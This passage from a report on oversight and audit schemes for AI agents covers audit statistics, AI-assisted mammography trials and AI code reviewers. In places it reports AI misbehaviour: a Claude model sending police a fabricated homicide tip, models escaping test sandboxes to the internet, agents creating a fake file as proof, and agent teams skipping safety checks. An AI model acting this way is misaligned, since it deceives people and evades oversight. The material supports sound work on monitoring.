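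Developers describe themselves as stricter than that. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, 61.1% of whom said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These are stated intentions, and the respondents may work on different projects from those in the GitHub studies. For actual behaviour, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code, which may mean closer scrutiny or simply more faults to correct.

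Knowing that AI wrote the code may not make a reviewer more careful. In an experiment reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Limiting the complexity of each change may therefore help more than telling reviewers that an agent wrote it.

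### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after outages linked to AI coding tools, Amazon would require a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the reported source as an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about problems with the shopping site.

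Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports describe broader restrictions on code changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail business. The Financial Times had seen an early version of a meeting document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but that reference was deleted before the meeting. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* cites a Business Insider report that the temporary measures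 covered about 335 systems.

Amazon's denial and the later reports can both be true if the extra checks applied to every change in those systems, whether or not AI had helped. The reported rule requiring senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes is still disputed, so it is not a reliable precedent.

A clearer case came earlier, in December 2025, when an incident at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disrupted a service that customers use to track their costs. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, the Financial Times blamed Amazon's AI tool Kiro, while Amazon blamed user error in setting access controls. The Stack reports that Amazon nevertheless introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

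Basing extra review on the importance of the system is more practical than basing it on AI use, because a team can list its critical systems in advance but would have to rely on engineers to admit that they had used AI. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, and consider that a minimum because many tools leave no trace. Neither rule would have prevented the wiki mistake if the second engineer had trusted the same outdated page.

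## Auditing a sample of past reviews

Having a second reviewer audit a sample of past decisions takes less work than requiring a second engineer to approve every change, and it doesn't delay the work because the decisions have already been made. For a team that makes 10,000 decisions a month, a 5% audit adds 500 reviews, while a full second review adds 10,000.

An audit directly corrects very few errors. If reviewers let 40 errors through in a month, a 5% sample of that month's decisions will contain two of them on average, and those two may already have caused harm. Most of an audit's value therefore has to come from showing how often reviewers miss errors, and from making them more careful with the 95% of decisions that nobody will re-examine.

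### Back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on deterrence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure emissions. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants typically paid less than it cost to take all the readings, so auditors must often have skipped some.

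Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them (233, according to 3ie, which helped to fund the trial). For those plants, four things changed:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
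2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency measured the same pollutants again at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

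The pollution auditors correspond to human reviewers, and the back-checks correspond to audits of their reviews. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the agency to a random sample of the other plants to see how auditors behaved under the old arrangement. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

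Under the new arrangement, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit, which brought the rate down to about 6%. The old reports had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new ones closed 50% to 70% of that gap. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more honestly under the new arrangement, so better auditors don't explain the change.

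About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The trial can't show how much of this the back-checks achieved, because all four changes were introduced together. A plant could no longer drop an honest auditor, and a higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Either change could have improved reporting without back-checks. A third group of plants with no back-checks but the other changes would have helped, though it could not have included accuracy pay, which depends on back-checks to measure accuracy. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay had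 an effect of its own. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high, so the effects of pay and audits may depend on each other.

Auditing may also produce less than an 80% improvement when reviewers are merely complacent, because an audit is less likely to catch them. A pollution auditor who invents a reading faces a one-in-five chance that the agency will measure the real value. A reviewer who approves an item without reading it is usually right by luck. If 2% of items contain an error and the organisation re-examines 20% of items, an unread approval has only a 0.4% chance of being both wrong and audited. The reviewer would have to approve about 50 items unread to run the same risk as a pollution auditor who invents one reading.

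Auditors can strengthen the deterrent by checking what the reviewer looked at, such as whether they opened the files, as well as whether the verdict was right. Planted errors would also make careless reviewers more likely to be caught. Duflo and colleagues regard back-checks as a good substitute for planting in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own, but that argument is weaker when real errors are rare.

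### How many decisions to audit

Suppose a share *f* of all decisions would fail an audit, and auditors pick *n* of them at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Bodkin and colleagues used this formula to plan audits at AI companies. The table gives their figures, plus a row for a failure rate of 1%.

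| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

A small audit can reveal a widespread problem but will probably miss a rare one. If 17 audits all find no failures, a manager can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 16%.

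Finding a failure is also much easier than measuring the failure rate. If 4 of 17 audited decisions fail, the estimated failure rate is 24%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 47%. That justifies a closer look, but the interval is far too wide to show whether this quarter was worse than the last.

The formula holds only if auditors recognise every failure. If they catch only 80% of them, a 5% failure rate looks like 4%, and they need 113 audits instead of 90 for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

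It also assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't, because a careless team tends to be careless about everything. Suppose that five of 20 teams fail every audit and the other 15 always pass. The failure rate is 25%, so 17 audits ought to be plenty. But if the auditors save time by doing all 17 in four randomly chosen teams, they have only a 72% chance of including a bad one. If they audit 17 different teams once each, they are certain to include a bad one, because only 15 teams are good.

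### Choosing which decisions to audit

Auditors can spread audits across teams with stratified sampling, in which they group decisions, for example by team or level of risk, and draw at random from each group. Simple random sampling gives every decision the same chance of being audited but may leave out a small team. In risk-based selection, auditors pick decisions that look suspicious.

Risk-based selection finds more failures per audit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions carry a warning sign, such as approval of a long change within seconds. Of these, 28 are wrong, compared with 18 of the other 900. An auditor who examines 25 decisions with the warning sign will find about 7 wrong ones, compared with about 1 in a random sample of 25. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend relying more on such signs when failures are rare.

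But 18 of the 46 wrong decisions have no warning sign, so an auditor who checks only decisions with the sign will never see them. Reviewers who work out what triggers an audit can also avoid it, perhaps by leaving a change open for ten minutes before they approve it. Selecting a share of the audits at random gives every decision some chance of being audited.

Only the randomly selected decisions can show a trend. If auditors find failures in 20% of suspicious decisions one quarter and 30% the next, the reviewers may have become worse or the auditors may have become better at choosing. Auditors should therefore record results from the two kinds of selection separately. In the example, auditors who examined 25 decisions with the warning sign and 50 without it would find about 7 and 1 wrong. Pooling the groups gives 8 out of 75, or 11%, but weighting each group's failure rate by its share of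 all decisions gives the true rate, 10% × 28% + 90% × 2% = 4.6%. Comparing the two groups also shows whether the warning sign predicts failures, and auditors should drop it if it doesn't.

To estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, an organisation has to audit the items they approved, because those contain the errors they missed. Suppose reviewers flag 200 of 10,000 items, and 160 of those flags are real errors. Auditors re-examine 500 of the 9,800 approved items and find 2 missed errors, which implies about 39 missed errors among all approved items and a catch rate of about 80%. Because this estimate is based on only two misses, its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 53% to 97%. Testing reviewers with 50 planted errors would give a narrower interval and require a tenth of the reading, but the result would apply only to the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

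### Estimating what both reviewers missed

An auditor can overlook the same errors as the original reviewer, so the two may not find every error between them. If the auditor doesn't see the reviewer's findings, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

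Say the first reviewer found 24 errors in the sample, the auditor found 20, and 16 were the same. The auditor found 16 of the first reviewer's 24, or two-thirds. If that is the auditor's catch rate for errors in general, then the 20 errors they found are two-thirds of the total, which must be 30. The general formula is

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × auditor's errors) / errors both found = 24 × 20 / 16 = 30.

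Together the two reviewers found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different errors out of an estimated 30, so about 2 remain unseen. The first reviewer caught 16 of the 20 errors the second found, which gives an estimated catch rate of 80%. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total as high as about 33.

Correlated misses are the bigger problem, because they make the estimate too low. In the earlier example of 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, each reviewer finds 80 of the 100, and about 70 of those are the same. The formula gives a total of 91, and the reviewers have found 90 between them, so only about one error seems to be left. About ten are left, nearly all of them hard. The calculation can't reveal errors that neither reviewer can see, so a manager should treat the result as a minimum.

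Mistaken flags, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If 4 of the first reviewer's 24 "errors" are actually sound and the auditor flagged none of them, removing them lowers the estimated total from 30 to 25. Someone therefore has to confirm the findings before calculating the estimate. The estimate is also too high if the reviewer and auditor look for different things, such as security flaws and faulty calculations, because they will then share few findings however thorough they are.

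### Examining people instead of their decisions

An auditor who re-examines an approval learns whether it was right, but a reviewer can be right without having understood anything. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test that understanding at AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. They designed the procedure for outside auditors, though a company could also run it internally:

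1. Auditors with the expertise of the company's own researchers learn its systems and then follow its work from inside.
2. They select a contribution, meaning a unit of work for which particular people are responsible, such as an experiment or a change to the way the company trains a model. It may include hundreds of runs by AI agents. Auditors choose some contributions at random or by stratified sampling, and others because they are important or show signs that nobody read the output closely.
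3. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the people responsible. They may drop a case if the risk is low or the records already show understanding, but must explain why in writing. They may not drop one that came up in the random or stratified sample.
4. They call the contributors to an oral examination at short notice, to leave little time for cramming. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers.
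5. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. To pass, at least one contributor must be able to explain each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field in general can't.
6. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team has filled the gap and the auditors have verified it. Repeated failures cost the unit its authority to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. The contributors can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force meanwhile, and the company may not discipline them for failing.
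7. New auditors periodically take over each team.

A pass means that somebody understood the work, but the work may still be unsound. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of comprehension, so a team that understood its experiment but drew the wrong conclusion can pass. A company would still need ordinary audits to learn how many errors its reviewers miss.

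Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months full-time, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of the company's staff time. At that rate of about 45 auditor hours per audit, the 90 audits needed for a 99% chance of finding a 5% failure rate would take about 4,100 hours, or more than two person-years. A large AI company can afford this, but finding auditors who are expert enough to examine its researchers and don't depend on it for their income is harder.

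Gujarat's old arrangement shows what can go wrong when the audited party chooses and pays its auditor. Bodkin and colleagues see the same conflict of interest and suggest mandatory audits in which the company can't pick its auditor. For now, companies give evaluators access voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

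Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit, and even the published worked examples are fictional. Bodkin and colleagues concede that finding few gaps in the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. One check would be to slip in people who had no part in the work and had only a day to study it. If they passed, the examination would not be measuring whether staff understood their work.

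Their main test of the grading is also weaker than it looks. They want two auditors, grading separately, to agree on at least 90% of ratings. But if each auditor independently passed a random 95% of topics and failed the rest, they would still agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, would be more informative.

They also expect staff to study their work more closely if they know they may be examined on it. That may happen, but in a study by Mosier and colleagues, imposed accountability made no significant difference to airline pilots. A comprehension audit has more serious consequences than those pilots faced, which is a reason to test its deterrent effect rather than assume it.

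### How long an error stays hidden

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for tips, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

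Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say the company told them nine days after that, on 7 October, though Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because the website had marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. For the same reason, nobody outside Anthropic was likely to notice it and complain, so the company had to look through its own records to find it.

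How long that takes depends on how much of the record auditors read and how soon they read it. If a bad action happens λ times a day on average, auditors sample a share *s* of all actions, and each sampled action waits *L* days before somebody reads it, the average time to discovery is

1/(*s*λ) + *L* days,

and by then the number of bad actions is about 1/*s* + λ*L*. The table compares a rare action with a frequent one, on the assumption that the auditor recognises it.

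| Audit | Bad action once a week | Bad action 20 times a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% sample, read after 14 days | 154 days, 22 actions | 15 days, 300 actions |
| 20% sample, read after 14 days | 49 days, 7 actions | 14 days, 285 actions |
| 5% sample, read after 1 day | 141 days, 20 actions | 2 days, 40 actions |

Reading a larger share helps most when an action is rare. If the action is frequent, the sample soon includes an example, and almost all the damage happens while that example waits to be read. Sampling works worst for a single action such as the false tip, because a 5% audit has a 95% chance of never finding it, however quickly the auditor reads.

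Reading the tip might not have been enough either. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. An auditor checking the action against that list could have passed it as permitted. Auditors need to ask how an action affected other people as well as whether it broke a rule.

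For rare and serious actions, software can search all the records instead of a sample. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes such a search, for models that had reached the open internet during security tests. If, hypothetically, ten of those transcripts had contained an incident, a random 1% sample would have given reviewers nearly five million transcripts to read and about a 10% chance that any of them contained one.

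Software can also shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. After the false tip and similar incidents, Anthropic built more tools, which blocked all the known cases in testing. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

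A tool's success on known cases doesn't show how well it will detect new kinds of misbehaviour. To estimate what it misses, people have to audit a random sample of the actions it let through.

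## Replacing one of two reviewers with an AI

A second reviewer roughly doubles the human time spent on each item. An organisation could save much of that time if an AI did one of the two reviews, and several breast screening programmes have tried this. An AI doesn't tire, but it may miss the same errors as its human partner or the AI agent whose work it checks. The remaining human reviewer may also rely on it too much.

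### How a Swedish trial divided the work

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial that enrolled 105,934 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read the mammograms as usual, and the second could see the first one's verdict. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened for the other half:

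1. An AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale that put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. Radiologists knew the score from the start but first read the images without any marks from the AI. If the score was 8 or higher, they then read them again with suspicious areas marked.
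4. The software flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. Radiologists could refer doubtful cases to a meeting where two of them decided together.

At least one human read every woman's mammograms, and the AI's score determined whether a second human read them too. Earlier studies of the same software suggested that this would be efficient, because 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10.

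In the English programme, second readers examined 1,284 women for each extra cancer they found. If they had examined only the riskiest tenth of women, and that tenth had included 88% of the extra cancers, they would have needed about 146 readings per extra cancer. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because cancers that only one reader notices tend to be small and may get lower risk scores.

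### More cancers found, but not clearly fewer missed

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported detection and workload for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
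|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Programme sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, which saves about 800 hours if each reading takes one minute. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers per woman screened in the AI group, with hardly any more false alarms.

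The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and narrowly did. ecancer reported the result as a 12% reduction, but an expert panel correctly called it non-significant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

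The statistically significant rise in sensitivity is easy to misread, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. It goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some of them would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). If screening with AI had found only 262 cancers, as screening without it did, its sensitivity would have been 76.2%, so fewer interval cancers account for only about 2.4 points of the 6.7-point gain.

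Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they were larger. Others may have been harmless. Twenty-three of the 76 were early, in situ cancers, though about half of those were the more dangerous high-grade kind.

MASAI tested the routing, visible scores, marks and recall instruction together, so it can't show which helped. It also had no group in which a single radiologist worked without AI. Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, did all the reading at one hospital. The trial supports replacing most second readings with this arrangement, but doesn't show that the AI is as good as a radiologist.

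### Other programmes

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, hid the AI's results from the radiologists while they read the examinations, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Examinations that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and had a 4% lower recall rate.

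*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures from two larger programmes. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens after the programme introduced AI, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gains.

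In November 2026 England began a much larger trial called EDITH, which has a budget of £10 million and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). If half the women form a comparison group, the uncertainty about interval cancers should be about 12% either way, compared with roughly 30% in MASAI. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

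### What happens to the person who remains

These studies measured how well people and AI performed together, so a decline in the radiologists' own attention could have gone undetected. Psychologists in Berlin, who had already found loafing in human pairs, tested for such a decline by pairing people with a robot.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 44 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects, and the researchers analysed the results of 42. Some worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot appeared to have already marked the defects, though the researchers had prepared the marks. Every defect was marked in the first three-quarters of the session, but five in the last quarter were not. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people who followed the robot.

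Both groups spent the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. The researchers suspect that people with the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a manager who tracks how long reviewers keep an item open would not notice the problem.

The evidence is only suggestive. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

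The robot's partners were less attentive than people working alone, but they still caught defects the robot missed. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and its partner typically found about three of the other five, so the pair missed fewer than two. That is far fewer than the 19 or so that a person working alone would have missed, having found about 80% of defects. If the robot's partners had been as attentive as the people working alone, the pair would have missed fewer than one defect, so the loss of attention roughly doubled the pair's misses.

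Wrong advice can do more damage than a missing mark. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82% and 46% of the time. A good screening system would be wrong much less often, which would limit the damage but might also make people trust it more.

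Routing also means that anyone who reads only the low-risk items will rarely see a real error. If screening finds 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, as in MASAI's AI group, and 88% of them are in the riskiest tenth, a radiologist who reads only the other nine-tenths will find fewer than one cancer per 1,000. Because of the prevalence effect, readers are most likely to overlook a cancer in the items that only one person reads. MASAI used separate worklists for single and double reading, but an organisation could mix them so that reviewers keep seeing real errors.

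### Who should look first

No trial seems to have directly compared the possible orders, but each has a different weakness.

| Order | Human work needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, with its result visible | Least, if the AI also decides who gets a second reader | The person follows wrong results or searches less carefully |
| Person first, then the AI's result | One full review per item, plus a second look at some | The person relaxes because the AI will check, or drops a correct flag |
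| Both blind | One full review per item, plus arbitration | The AI's false alarms take up arbitrators' time |

MASAI combined the first two orders by showing radiologists the AI's score at once but its marks only after a first look. ScreenTrustCAD used the blind order. Both had good results, so the order may matter less than the quality of the AI and what happens after a disagreement.

If a person has to examine the whole item anyway, it takes almost no extra work to ask for their verdict before showing them the AI's. The software can then show any marks the AI made, so the person can still notice what they missed. It should record both the first and final verdicts, and send the item to someone else if the person withdraws a serious flag only because the AI disagreed. An AI can also route items without showing anyone its score.

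### AI reviewers of AI-written code

Software teams increasingly use a general-purpose AI model as a code reviewer, sometimes one from the same company as the agent that wrote the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models in November 2026. Each model reviewed the same 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests or comparison with the official fix showed that 55 were wrong.

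The models could read the whole program and run their own tests. The researchers also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model and effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus, high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
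| Sonnet, high | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku, high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

Even the best reviewer, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong changes. If 167 of every 1,000 changes are wrong, as the researchers estimate for Django, Opus would stop about 91 of the wrong changes and 48 correct ones, and reviewing all 1,000 would cost $120. The share of accepted changes that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%. That is a cheap extra check, but a team that relied on it alone would still accept 76 wrong changes.

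At low effort, Opus sometimes approved changes with hardly any checking. It returned 18 verdicts with no recorded reasoning, and all 18 were approvals, including six of wrong changes. This looks like approval fatigue in people, but repetition can't be the cause because each review started afresh.

The labels may make the models look worse than they are. In a later analysis, an AI judged that for 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the original request might not require what the strict test checked, so some of those acceptances may have been reasonable. People did not review the same changes, so the study can't show whether a human would have done better. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved only 39% of silent defects, though they had different tasks.

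AI reviewers do worse when there is no test to run. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for coin tosses. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for that model is about 50% to 69%. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one below it. A model's skill at finding bugs is therefore little reason to let it replace a person who judges whether a project is worth doing.

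### When reviewers share blind spots

A second AI review adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Opus accepted 26 wrong changes at medium effort and 25 at high effort, and 24 of them were the same. The joint-miss formula from double reading gives a correlation of about 0.89 for Opus, 0.65 for Sonnet and 0.47 for Haiku, compared with an estimated 0.33 to 0.62 for pairs of English radiologists. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort Opus reviews with the same settings, no verdict changed.

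Using a different model from the same family may not help enough. The three Claude models also reviewed three changes, two of them wrong, that a software error had kept out of the main sample. Every model accepted all three changes at every effort level. If their misses were independent, the three models at high effort would all accept a given wrong change only about 11% of the time. Two wrong changes of one unusual kind are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that three reviewers can all miss the same errors.

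Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.

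One likely reason is that models learn from much of the same text and code. If a common example online handles dates wrongly, the agent may copy the mistake and the reviewer may accept it. Opus could reproduce 67% of the new lines in the official Django fixes from the problem descriptions alone, which suggests that it had seen many of the fixes in training. In reviews where its memory of the fix seemed to decide the outcome, it accepted 71% of wrong changes, compared with 46% in the others. It may have approved code because the code resembled a familiar fix, or those changes may have been harder to judge.

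The agent and the reviewer may also work from the same incomplete instructions. If the instructions don't mention that two customers can share a name, both may overlook this. A team can reduce this problem by giving the reviewer different evidence, such as a record of what the program did with real data.

The changes in the Django study came from many agents, so it couldn't show whether a model is especially likely to miss errors made by models in its own family. A team can test this by collecting confirmed errors from its agent and measuring how many each candidate reviewer catches. The best choice is the candidate that catches the most errors the existing reviewer misses, even if another catches more errors overall.

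### Responsibility in teams of agents

Agents can also let an error through because none of them is responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

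With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model that behaves well alone, or in a team on one task, may behave differently in a team on another task.

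In the sepsis task, team members were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained the gap on the news task much less clearly. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. It resembles social loafing, but the agents may have been following instructions to stick to their own part of the work.

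Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, peer review among programmers, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to focus on safety. Telling every programmer that they were responsible for safety also did not reliably close the gap.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure the finished system was safe and could change any file to fix it. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, though the effect varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification from the manager and raised the share by 32 percentage points.

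The score partly reflects a choice between two goals, and the researchers treated the single agent's choice as the right one. They also tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to classify the agents' behaviour. Still, the result suggests giving one AI reviewer the whole system to test, and the authority to fix it, before adding more reviewers for its parts. If that reviewer uses the same model as the rest of the team, a person or a different system has to look for the errors that model tends to miss.

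## Choosing and costing a scheme for AI agents

Even with AI reviewers, people have to look for the errors those reviewers miss, and they can't read everything a fleet of agents does. An organisation has to decide which actions a person should review and whether an extra hour is better spent on a second reading, an audit or a break.

### What is different about agents

Agents produce more than people can read. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study of its own workforce. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week. Interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer.

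When an agent has to wait for approval, people feel pressure to approve quickly. But most agents can pause safely until somebody is ready, which is an advantage over air traffic control, where an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the controller thinks.

Errors can also spread over many steps, none of which looks wrong by itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes four agents that were organising an event together in 2025. One referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a plausible name. The agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real, and the group spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A reviewer judging only the creation of the empty file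 could have approved it without making a mistake. To catch an error like this, someone has to periodically check the whole chain of work against its original sources.

Reviewers may not have an independent opinion of the work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI coding agent and make a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

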